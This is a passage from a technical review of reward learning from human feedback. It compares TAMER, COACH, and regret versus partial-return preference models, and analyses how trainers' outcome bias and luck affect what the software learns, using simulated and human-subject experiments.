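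The human study had eight participants, seven of whom rated a robot arm reaching for a target and six of whom rated a hopping robot. The researchers used 100 ratings per person and task, and trained five reward functions from each set. R4's final return averaged −27.65 for the arm, compared with −44.62 for White and colleagues' method, and 1,410 for the hopper, compared with 724. Both methods learned from ratings, so the study doesn't show whether people's ratings work better than their comparisons. Only the simulated tests in these 2026 experiments compare the two kinds of feedback.

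Participants could choose their own scale, and used between 4 and 12 classes. They could add a lower rating, such as −1, for a clip worse than any they had rated so far. This partly fixes the problem of a capped scale. A trainer who rated a win 5, safety 3 and a loss −1 would give the gamble an average of 2.6, correctly below safety. But R4 numbers the classes in order, so it keeps the full gap between 3 and −1 only if other clips received the ratings in between.

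Neither White and colleagues nor Kharyal and colleagues describe random outcomes in their tests, which used simulated robots of the kind that Paster and colleagues called deterministic or nearly so. The tests show that people can give useful ratings quickly, but not how those people would rate a clip that turned out well by luck.

### TAMER

A trainer can also score a system while it acts, by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a framework for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The software learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for action a in state s. After each score h, it moves its prediction towards h by a fraction of the error h − Ĥ(s, a). It then picks the action with the highest predicted score.

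TAMER doesn't add up future scores, because it assumes the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. Kaufmann and colleagues say it treats feedback as samples of the optimal action value, Q*. If those samples include the luck of each result, TAMER's predictions average the luck out, as least squares does, provided the scores are in proportion to the results.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people training a Tetris player and 19 training a car to climb out of a valley. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' systems cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Some automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games.

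The next piece in Tetris is random, and Knox and Stone attribute the variation in later scores to this randomness. The software described each placement by how the board looked before the next piece appeared, so Ĥ could not assign credit to a lucky piece directly. But the experiment didn't measure whether trainers praised a placement more when a helpful piece followed.

TAMER ignores a score of zero, because silence may mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention. In the gamble, if a trainer praised wins and stayed silent after losses, TAMER would learn only from the wins. It would value the gamble at 5, no matter how often the gamble lost.

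TAMER also tries only the action it currently rates highest. If early luck makes a losing gamble look good, the system keeps gambling, and the losses correct the error. The effect of bad luck on a good gamble can last much longer. Suppose the loss were 4, making the gamble worth 1.4 on average. The first attempt would still have a 40% chance of losing. If it lost, a trainer who scored only results would have given the gamble a negative score and safety no score, so the system would choose safety from then on. Knox and Stone answer that a good trainer punishes any undesired action until the system tries another, but to punish playing safe, a trainer would have to know that the gamble was worthwhile.

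### COACH and feedback that depends on current behaviour

Both TAMER and ordinary rating methods assume that an action deserves the same score whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward), with 0 meaning "do nothing".

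Participants first learned that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. For two runs, whatever the feedback, a bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. In the third run, every dog took the alright route, so the first step of that run was the same for everyone and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

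| Behaviour in the first two runs | Change in the third run | Mean score for its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 |

The score for the improving dog differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People rewarded a step that was better than the dog's usual behaviour and punished the same step when it wasn't.

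MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as an advantage relative to the current policy, π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π and V^π are expected returns if the system keeps behaving as it does now. Unlike the optimal advantage, this current advantage can be positive even for a poor action if the system usually does something worse. Adding a third action that always loses 5 to the gamble shows the difference.

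| What the system usually does | Current advantage of the risky action | Current advantage of the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure loss of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gambles | 0 | 1 |
| Plays safe | −1 | 0 |

The optimal advantages are −1 and 0 in every row. A trainer might therefore praise the gamble early in training and punish it later without changing their mind about its value.

The dog study fits neither formula exactly. Optimal advantage can't explain the positive score for the improving dog. Under current advantage, the steady dog should have scored about zero because it was doing what it usually did, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with the shortest route. The study shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it doesn't show how feedback responds to luck, because the dog's moves were fixed in advance and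 the task involved no chance.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for this kind of feedback. It has no reward function, and each score directly raises or lowers the probability of the action that earned it. This matters because scores from different stages of training aren't comparable. Suppose a trainer scores the gamble 4 while the system is taking the sure loss, and later scores the sure loss 1 while the system is gambling. TAMER would rate gambling higher, and because it ignores zeros, the trainer's silence about further gambling would not correct this. COACH would respond to the later score by making the sure loss more likely.

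A robot trained by one of the researchers showed a similar difference. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single, weaker reward for staying still, TAMER lowered its estimate for that action and the robot moved off. There was only one trainer, who knew both algorithms, so this is more a demonstration than a comparison.

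### When the trainer has seen the result

A trainer who calculated either kind of advantage exactly would score a win and a loss the same, but people using either definition may still be influenced by a result they have seen.

COACH requires less than this. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a policy that no small change can improve if each action's average score equals Q^π(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for all actions. Individual scores can therefore include luck. If the system usually gambles, its expected reward is −1, and a trainer who scores results against that expectation gives a win 6 and a loss −9. These scores are the luck terms, and their average is zero, the gamble's current advantage. If the system usually plays safe, its expected reward is 0, so the scores are 5 and −10, with an average of −1.

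*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version that also spreads each score over earlier actions converges if the feedback equals the current advantage. Later advantages average zero under the current policy, so spreading them backwards doesn't favour any earlier action on average.

Even outcome bias can cancel out if it works equally in both directions. Suppose the trainer knows the odds and the system usually plays safe, but the trainer adds a share λ of the luck term to the correct score of −1. A win then scores −1 + 6λ and a loss −1 − 9λ, which still average −1. If the trainer rewarded good luck but didn't penalise bad luck, the average would be −1 + 3.6λ, and the system would start to gamble once λ was above about 0.28. A trainer who penalised only bad luck, as people tended to in Cushman and colleagues' dice game, could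 make the system avoid a gamble worth taking.

Coarse scores can cause the same problem as the five-point scale. The version of COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) accepts only −1, 0 and 1. If the system usually plays safe and a trainer gives 1 for each win and −1 for each loss, the gamble's average score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this is positive, COACH learns to gamble, even though the gamble's true advantage is −1.

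In live training, it is difficult for people to score an action before seeing its result. They take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, while MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH allows for the delay by assigning each score to an earlier action, but the trainer may still have seen the result before scoring. Letting trainers give larger scores is easier. Real-time COACH adds up repeated button presses, so a trainer could press the negative button ten times after a loss and the positive button five times after a win, which would restore the correct average.

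## Tests with simulated trainers

A person's true reward function is hidden, so it is hard to tell whether software has learned it correctly. With a simulated trainer, the researcher writes the true reward function and keeps it from the learner. A program then uses that function and a chosen preference model to label pairs of segments. The researcher can train a policy on the learned rewards and measure how much true reward the policy collects. The program can produce thousands of labels at almost no cost, and its error rate is known.

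The main weakness of simulated trainers is that they follow whatever preference model the researcher gives them. In most of their simulations, Knox and colleagues used the same preference model to generate the labels and to learn from them. This tests how well a model would work if people followed it perfectly, but it can't show whether they do. If they don't, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn, the software may learn a poor approximation of what people want.

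### Estimating regret from stored policies

Calculating regret exactly would require solving the whole task again each time the software adjusts r̂. This would have been slow, because the regret learner in these tests made 5,000 passes through its data.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced successor features, the shortcut that Knox and colleagues use. This method separates what a policy causes to happen from how much reward those events bring. The reward for a step has to be a weighted sum:

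r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ lists the events in the step, such as crossing a brick cell or reaching the goal, and w lists the reward for each event. The successor features of a policy π are the expected totals of these events after the system takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … ]

The policy's action value is then Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

Suppose the software has stored two policies for a delivery vehicle. One takes a direct route to the goal over two plain cells and two brick cells, and the other takes a detour over seven plain cells. If the reward is −1 for a plain cell, −2 for a brick cell and +50 for the goal, the direct route is worth 50 − 2 − 4 = 44 and the detour is worth 50 − 7 = 43. The software uses the higher value, 44, as its estimate of V*. If a new w changes the reward for a brick cell to −5, the direct route is worth 38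 and the detour is still worth 43. The software then switches to the detour and changes its estimate to 43, without planning a new route.

Knox and colleagues' full procedure has five steps:

1. Create a random reward function by drawing the reward for each event from nine values between −50 and 50.
2. Find the best policy for that function and record its successor features. The software does this with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it can lead to.
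3. Repeat until 300 policies in a row duplicate ones already stored.
4. Delete any stored policy that is also optimal under the true reward function, because a real application would be unlikely to have it.
5. Use the stored policies to estimate V* and Q* under the current w, calculate the regret of each labelled segment, and adjust w to reduce the loss. Repeat this step until training ends.

The estimates of V* and Q* can be too low but not too high, because no stored policy can do better than the best possible one. Barreto and colleagues prove that a system should do well on a new task if it has already seen a similar one, so the estimates should be good when at least one stored policy suits the current w. The software replaces the maximum with a weighted average that puts most of the weight on the highest values, so that it can calculate how to adjust w.

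Because successor features are expected totals, they already average over chance, provided the software used the right odds when it computed them.

Larger tasks would need other ways to get the totals and the list of events. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) notes that any temporal-difference algorithm, the standard family of methods for estimating values from experience, can learn successor features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) combines successor features with neural networks and proves performance guarantees even for rewards that are not an exact weighted sum of the listed events. Knox and colleagues suggest adding a new policy for the current r̂ from time to time during learning, but their experiments used a fixed set of policies.

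### One hundred grid worlds without chance

For their main simulation, Knox and colleagues generated 100 deterministic delivery tasks. The grids were 5, 6 or 10 cells high and 3, 6, 10 or 15 cells wide. Each had one goal and randomly placed failure cells, mildly bad cells and mildly good cells. Each move on an ordinary cell gave a reward of −1. Each segment had a random start and three random actions. Both learners received the same pairs of segments, but each learner's labels came from its own model. The number of labelled pairs ranged from 3 to 3,000.

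The researchers scored each learned reward function by the true return of its best policy, on a scale where 0 is the return from random actions and 1 is the best possible return. They called scores above 0.9 near-optimal. The table shows how many of the 100 worlds each learner solved near-optimally.

| Labelled pairs | Both learners | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
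| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Knox and colleagues ran the comparison with error-free labels and with labels that had logistic errors, but they do not specify which labels these counts come from. They report that regret did better at every dataset size with both kinds of labels.

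The biggest practical difference is how much data each learner needed. With 300 labels, the regret learner solved 97 worlds, while the partial return learner solved 91 with 3,000. The final row is weaker evidence because the learners' results differed in only 11 worlds. If neither learner were better, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about 23% of the time. The returns provide stronger evidence because they also show differences when both learners fall on the same side of the 0.9 threshold. When the researchers compared the two returns in each world, the difference was statistically significant in all but 2 of the 14 tests, and those two used only three labels.

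Knox and colleagues also gave the partial return learner some help. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change partial return labels, but it can make a vehicle avoid its goal. To prevent this, they fixed the reward after the end of a task at zero and included segments that ended early. Comparing a vehicle that stops after one move with one that keeps driving can show whether the reward for moving is negative. Without these segments, the partial return learner did worse, while the regret learner seemed unaffected. The fix assumes that trainers also value the time after the end at zero, which Knox and colleagues doubt is always true. For example, a trainer may think a vehicle that finishes early can start another useful job.

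In a separate test on 30 worlds, with segments of 1 to 20 steps, the partial return learner improved markedly with longer segments when labels were error-free, while the regret learner showed no significant change. At 20 steps, the two performed about equally well, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead. This makes sense because a longer segment shows more of an action's consequences, so the trainer has less to imagine.

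None of these results concerns luck. The 100 worlds had no randomness, so they show the benefit of counting what lies ahead at the end of a clip but can't show any benefit from ignoring luck.

### End cells that pay at even odds

Knox and colleagues tested the effect of chance separately, on grids of 5 × 5 cells. Each grid had one safe end cell, which always gave a reward of 50, and one, two or seven risky end cells, which gave either a high or a low reward with equal probability. Every other move gave a reward of −1. The researchers tried four pairs of high and low rewards, with ten worlds for each and 3,000 labelled pairs per world. The table shows the number of worlds out of ten in which the learned policy was near-optimal. As before, each model learned from its own labels.

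| Risky cell pays | Average | Regret, error-free labels | Regret, noisy labels | Partial return, error-free labels | Partial return, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Regret succeeded in every condition. Knox and colleagues' only explanation for partial return's failures is their proof that error-free comparisons of results may not reveal the sizes of the rewards. The proof doesn't explain why partial return succeeded with noisy labels in one condition and not the other, but the payoffs may explain the difference.

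Two of the conditions were easy. When the risky cell gives a reward of 1 or −50, even the higher reward is worse than the safe cell's, so the order of the results is enough to show which cell is better. When it gives 100 or −1, its average reward is only 0.5 below the safe cell's, less than the penalty for one move, so the vehicle can head for whichever end cell is closer, and a wrong choice wastes only a few moves.

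In the other two conditions, the vehicle should seek out the risky cell when its reward is 1,000 or −50, and avoid it when its reward is 100 or −1,000. Yet a trainer who judges by partial return gives practically the same labels in both. The trainer ranks clips that end in a win first, then clips that end in the safe cell, then clips that reach no end cell, and finally clips that end in a loss. The partial returns of clips from different groups differ by at least 47, so under the logistic formula the trainer misjudges fewer than one in 10²⁰ of these comparisons. Mistakes are common only between clips from the same group that differ by a move or two, and they are equally common in both conditions. The labels therefore contain no usable information about whether the vehicle should seek out the risky cell.

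The ten successes with noisy labels therefore do not show that the learner inferred the size of the loss from the trainer's mistakes. The learner probably avoided the risky cell in both conditions, and avoiding it was right in only one of them. A rough calculation suggests why. The trainer sometimes misranks clips that differ by one move, and from these mistakes the learner infers that each move lowers the reward by about 1. The trainer never confuses the end results, so the learner can place their values much further apart. If it spaced the four kinds of clip 20 apart, a win would be worth about 40, the safe cell 20, an unfinished clip 0 and a loss −20. The risky cell would then average 10, 10 less than the safe cell. No two cells on the grid are more than eight moves apart, so the vehicle would always go to the safe cell.

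Error-free labels also fix the order of clips that differ by one move, so the learner has no reason to make the penalty for a move small compared with the rewards for the end results. The smallest rewards that keep each clip's total at least 1 above the next are −1 for a move, 3 for a win, 0 for the safe cell and −4 for a loss. With these rewards, the risky cell would average −0.5, and the vehicle would go to whichever end cell was nearer. It would choose the risky cell from some starting cells and the safe cell from others, which is wrong in both conditions. This explanation is tentative because Knox and colleagues do not report the rewards that the software learned, but it fits the pattern in the table.

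The failure with noisy labels also depends on how large the payoffs are compared with the trainer's errors. If every reward were a hundred times smaller, the safe cell would pay 0.5, and a win would pay 10 in one condition and 1 in the other. The trainer would prefer the win to the safe cell almost every time in the first condition but 62% of the time in the second. With 3,000 pairs, the learner might then tell the two conditions apart.

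Regret labels differ between the two conditions at any scale, because the trainer compares the risky cell's average payoff with the safe cell's. The serious mistake is driving into the safe cell when the risky cell is worth 475, and driving into the risky cell when it is worth −450. But the experiment doesn't show that regret succeeded because it removes luck. Regret also includes the values of the start and end states, which partial return leaves out, and those values alone could have distinguished the two conditions.

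Suppose a vehicle starts one move from each kind of end cell. If the risky cell is worth 475, ending in the safe cell lowers the expected return from 475 to 50. Driving around for three moves and finishing two moves from each cell lowers it by only 4. If the risky cell is worth −450, the start is worth 50, so ending in the safe cell leaves the expected return unchanged, while driving around still lowers it by 4. A trainer who judged by change in expected return would therefore prefer driving around in the first case and the safe cell in the second, even though this score includes luck. Researchers would need to run this third model on the same grids to find out whether removing luck adds any benefit, and Knox and colleagues report no such test.

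The conditions were also ideal for regret, because both the simulated trainer and the software that computed the values used the true odds. The experiment therefore does not test Marklund and Van Roy's objection that a trainer who is wrong about the odds would mislead the learner.

### When the labels come from the other model

Knox and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. Using the same 100 deterministic worlds, they trained the partial return learner on regret labels and the regret learner on partial return labels. They plot the results without giving exact figures. Each learner did best with labels from its own model, and the regret learner with regret labels did best overall. Of the two mismatched combinations, the partial return learner with regret labels did better. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to trainers who depart from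 it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains that a partial return learner given regret labels estimates the optimal advantage and treats it as the reward. The harm from this mistake is limited because the optimal advantage is highest for the best actions.

The opposite mismatch can prevent the learner from identifying the goal. A trainer who judges by partial return has no preference between two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it. The regret learner treats this as evidence that driving away is no worse than driving towards the goal, and fits its rewards accordingly.

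Knox and colleagues are not worried by this finding, because people do not appear to judge by partial return. But their evidence comes from a task without chance, so it doesn't rule out trainers who judge gambles by results. In Cushman and colleagues' dice game, some responders reacted only to the result and others to both the result and the choice, which suggests that real labels could mix both kinds of judgment.

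The swap test included no gambles, but the running example of a gamble shows how a mixture of trainers could affect what is learned. Suppose some trainers judge by partial return and the rest by regret, all with logistic errors, and each compares a risky clip with the safe one. Of the risky clips, 60% are wins and 40% are losses, which matches the true odds. The partial return learner can give a win and a loss different rewards, and the system then averages them using the true odds. The table shows how much higher or lower each learner would rate the gamble than the safe action, given unlimited labels. The true difference is −1.

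| Share of trainers judging by partial return | Partial return learner | Regret learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 50% | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| 75% | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.39 |

The regret learner has to predict the same answer for a winning clip and a losing one. When trainers' answers depend on the result, it can only average them, and it favours the gamble once about 71% of trainers judge by results. The partial return learner can attribute the different answers to the rewards for winning and losing, so it still avoids the gamble when a larger share of trainers judge this way.

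The learner that expects trainers to judge by results still fails when 90% of them do, though it is exactly right when all of them do. A trainer who judges by results almost never prefers a losing clip to a safe one, and the learner infers how bad the loss is from how rare that answer is. A trainer who judges by regret prefers the risky clip 27% of the time, including when it lost. These labels correctly judge the decision, but the learner treats them as judgements of the result. Even a few such trainers make preferences for the losing clip look common, so the learner concludes that the loss is mild.

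Neither learner is safe with a mixed group of trainers, and choosing the regret model because it performed better on regret-based labels could make the results worse. If the software had a record of how each trainer judged, it could fit the matching model to each group's labels, and it would learn from both groups to refuse the gamble.

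## Tests with human trainers

Knox and colleagues taught participants a reward function before asking for any preferences. Because they knew what the participants were supposed to want, they could check which preference model best explained the answers.

### The delivery task

Participants judged clips of a yellow van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the trip. Each move subtracted 1 on plain road and 2 on brick. Some cells held a coin that added 1 or a roadblock that subtracted 1. If the van tried to drive into a house or off the grid, it stayed where it was, but the penalty for moving still applied. The result of an action never depended on chance.

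The instructions described the rewards as dollars and the aim as making the van as profitable as possible. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then took two trips on the map used in the experiment. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, most of them three moves long. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers. Knox and colleagues deliberately used a map on which bad routes were easy to spot but the best one was hard to work out, so that they could test the regret model with trainers who sometimes missed the best decision.

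The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They removed 58 for scoring poorly in a quiz on the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it didn't. That left 50 people, about a third of the recruits, and 1,812 preferences. Excluding the rest may have favored every model that assumes the trainer understands the task.

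### Which model predicted the answers

For each model, the researchers used the true rewards, fitted only their overall scale, and measured the cross-entropy loss on answers not used in the fitting. The last column converts each loss into a probability. A model that assigned this probability to every actual answer would have the same loss.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
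| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but no model predicted individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because an answer of "same" adds at least 0.693 to the loss even if the model predicts a tie. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the models.

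The mixture scores a clip by a weighted sum of three quantities, and the researchers chose the weights that best fitted the answers:

score = −0.18 × V*(start state) + 0.34 × partial return + 0.32 × V*(end state)

If people judged purely by partial return, the first and last weights would be zero, and if they judged purely by regret, all three would be the same size, with the first negative. Dividing the weights by 0.34, the middle one, gives −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Participants therefore gave the van's prospects at the end of a clip almost as much weight as the rewards within it, but they gave where the van began only about half the weight it has in regret.

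For example, suppose two clips each show three faultless moves along plain road, but one van starts five moves closer to the destination. Both clips have a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0, so the two simpler models predict an even split. The mixture gives the closer van a lead of 5 × 0.32 − 5 × 0.18 = 0.7, so it predicts that people will prefer that clip about 67% of the time. Participants seem to have given the van some credit for its starting point, which did not result from its actions. This is another way in which judgements of a clip can depend on more than the decisions in it, though it differs from outcome noise because nothing random followed from the van's actions.

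Knox and colleagues also tested, without fitting any weights, whether people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's answers still correlated with the change in state value, with a coefficient of at least 0.3. This is good evidence against pure partial return, but it doesn't show how people treat luck, because change in expected return fits the result equally well.

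### Learning the rewards back

The researchers then hid the true rewards and tried to learn them from the answers. They divided the 1,812 preferences into equal parts, trained on each part separately, and measured how much true reward each resulting policy earned. With roughly 18 to 91 preferences in each part, the regret learner reached near-optimal performance more often. With about 181 or more, both learners always reached it, but the regret learner still earned more on average in every part except 3 of the 10 with 181 preferences. The main practical benefit of regret in this task was that it needed fewer labels, as it had with simulated trainers.

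The partial return learner would have done much worse without extra data. In the first round of data collection, the two vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before a trip ended, so the answers could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. When trained on those answers alone, the partial return learner always did worse than a van moving at random, while the regret learner was always near-optimal. The partial return learner's failure came from this gap in the data and had nothing to do with lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues collected a second round, with trips that ended at different times, solely to help that learner.

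### Trying to change how people answer

A designer can try to get people to label in the way a particular model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in a paper last revised in April 2026. All four researchers had worked on the delivery study, and they reused its grid for most of their experiments.

Each experiment without chance compared a control group with one group steered towards partial return and another steered towards regret. The table shows the share of answers that an error-free version of each model predicted correctly. The last column shows whether software that assumed the target model learned near-optimal behaviour more often from the steered group's answers than from the control group's.

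| Method | Target | People (steered / control) | Correct, control | Correct, steered | Better learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Show the statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Train, then switch task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
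| Train, then switch task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |

**Showing the statistic.** Participants compared clips while the screen showed each clip's score or "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use the number, but many evidently did, and the shift in answers was statistically significant for both numbers. Software can only display these numbers if it already knows the true rewards, and then there is no need to learn them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as proof that people's answers can be influenced, not as a practical method.

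The control group in this experiment probably came from the delivery study. Its second round supplied 375 preferences, which is the difference between the delivery study's total of 1,812 and its first-round count of 1,437. The two rounds involved 42 and 8 people, which adds up to the delivery study's 50. If most of the data are the same, the control result isn't a replication.

The overlap may also have affected the original finding. Every group in this experiment, including the control group, saw the opportunity cost of its own routes on the practice maps, and the researchers say they taught the task as Knox and colleagues had. The participants in the delivery study therefore probably saw software calculate regret before giving any preferences, which could have made them think in those terms.

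Control groups in the later training and rewording experiments suggest that the preference for looking ahead does not depend on having seen regret on a screen. People in these groups saw only the "score so far", which is partial return, while they practised. Regret still predicted 69% to 73% of their answers, compared with 54% to 60% for partial return. Both clips in each pair also started from the same cell, so people no longer had to allow for different starting points. This may partly explain why regret did so much better here than in the first experiment, where it predicted 55.9% of answers.

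**Training.** Ten people (the partial return group) learned to calculate the score so far, and ten (the regret group) learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. They practised on three sets of six pairs, with feedback on the last two sets. Then, for each of 50 new pairs, they were asked outright which path was higher on the measure they had learned. Both groups moved significantly towards their targets. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2.

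The regret lessons taught people to look ahead but not to ignore luck. The biggest possible final score depends on where the van ends up, so in a task with chance it would be higher after a lucky result. For two clips with the same start, this score gives exactly the same ranking as change in expected return. Using these lessons for a task with gambles would therefore train people to reward lucky results.

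The partial return group's answers fitted their model better than the control group's did, but the software learned poor behaviour from both. The clips came from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained trips that ended at different times, so the penalty for a move was again hard to determine. When the researchers added 50 simulated answers to pairs of this kind, the partial return learner improved. Getting people to follow a model is therefore of limited use if the clips they see don't allow the model to recover the rewards.

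The groups may also have differed in ways other than their training. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 recruits from both the control group and the partial return group for failing comprehension or attention checks, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

In practice, a designer would have to train people on a task with known rewards and then collect labels on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave new participants the same lessons on the delivery grid, then asked them about a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth past asteroids. The partial return training carried over to the new task, but the regret training did not.

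Training did not make the regret group's answers fit regret better than the control group's, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. On a scale where 7 meant very difficult, the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial return group at 1.2. The regret group also rated itself worse at working out its statistic, at 4.6 compared with 6.0, although it agreed with its rule more. It also had less room to improve, because regret already predicted 72.9% of the control group's answers. Software nevertheless learned better rewards from the regret group than from the control group. It is hard to credit the training for this when the answers fitted regret no better, and the difference may reflect chance variation between two groups of ten.

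**Rewording the question.** The last of these experiments changed only the question, which is the easiest thing for a designer to change. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret question was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted on which would work best.

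The question about immediate outcomes shifted answers significantly towards partial return. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. It lowered the loss under the regret model slightly (p = 0.685), but the share of answers that regret predicted correctly fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. The paper's summary table marks both of these results as trends in the intended direction, although the fall in correct predictions was in the opposite direction.

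### The experiment with random tunnels

None of these experiments could show whether people ignore luck. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with random exits to the delivery grid and made them free to use. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from the destination, because it will probably come out closer, and a bad decision when the van is near the destination, because it will probably come out further away. On the map in the experiment, it was right to enter the two leftmost tunnels and wrong to enter the two rightmost.

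A simplified case shows how a tunnel separates the two models. Suppose a van beside a tunnel is 13 moves from its destination and can use a tunnel only once. The possible exits are 2, 4 and 12 moves away, or 6 on average, so entering is the best choice. If the van instead drives on by one cell, it uses 1 move, and its best plan is then to turn back to the tunnel, which will take 7 more moves on average. Its regret is therefore 1 + 7 − 6 = 2.

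| Clip | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Enters, comes out 2 moves away | 0 | 4 |
| Enters, comes out 4 moves away | 0 | 2 |
| Enters, comes out 12 moves away | 0 | −6 |
| Drives on by one cell | 2 | −2 |

Given a choice between entering the tunnel and driving on, a trainer who judges by regret prefers entering 88% of the time, wherever the van comes out. A trainer who judges by change in expected return almost always prefers entering if the van comes out at either good exit, but only 2% of the time if it comes out at the bad one. The two trainers therefore favour different clips only when the right decision turns out badly or a wrong one turns out well. When neither van in a pair enters a tunnel, both models make the same prediction.

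Three groups of ten people each learned the rules, including the tunnels, and compared clips. Each group saw a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" This was the control question.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers intended this to produce answers based on regret.
- "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They intended this to produce answers based on change in expected return, by drawing attention to where the van ended up as well as what it had earned.

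The control group is the closest the experiment comes to showing how people answer without steering when luck is involved. An error-free version of change in expected return predicted 67.8% of its answers, and an error-free version of regret predicted 65.9%. The group gave at most 500 answers, so the gap amounts to fewer than ten. If the two models' predictions differed on more than about two dozen pairs, a gap that small could easily be chance. The paper does not report on how many pairs their predictions differed, or how many pairs contained a tunnel. If these clips also came from random moves, as in the other rewording experiment, most of them may have shown only ordinary driving.

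The two new questions had these effects on the fit to their target models:

| Question | Target model | Correct, control | Correct, new question | Test on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | p = 0.876 |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | p = 0.412 |

Neither intended shift was significant. For the question about decision-making, the loss under the regret model fell slightly, but so did the share of correct predictions. The lack of a significant shift is what one might expect from Baron and Hershey's experiments, in which asking students to judge the decision did not remove outcome bias. But with ten people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a useful effect in either direction.

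Participants may also have tried to judge the decision itself but made a mistake. To see that entering a tunnel is worthwhile, a participant has to estimate the distance from each possible exit and average the estimates. Someone who skipped this step might disapprove of a good decision without being influenced by its result. Their recorded answer would be the same as that of someone who was, so a low score for regret isn't necessarily a sign of outcome bias.

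The reward learning results were also mixed. Software that assumed change in expected return reached near-optimal performance more often with answers to the "start with" question than with the control group's answers. Software that assumed regret did better with answers about decision-making when it had more data, but the same or worse when it had less.

### The shift that nobody intended

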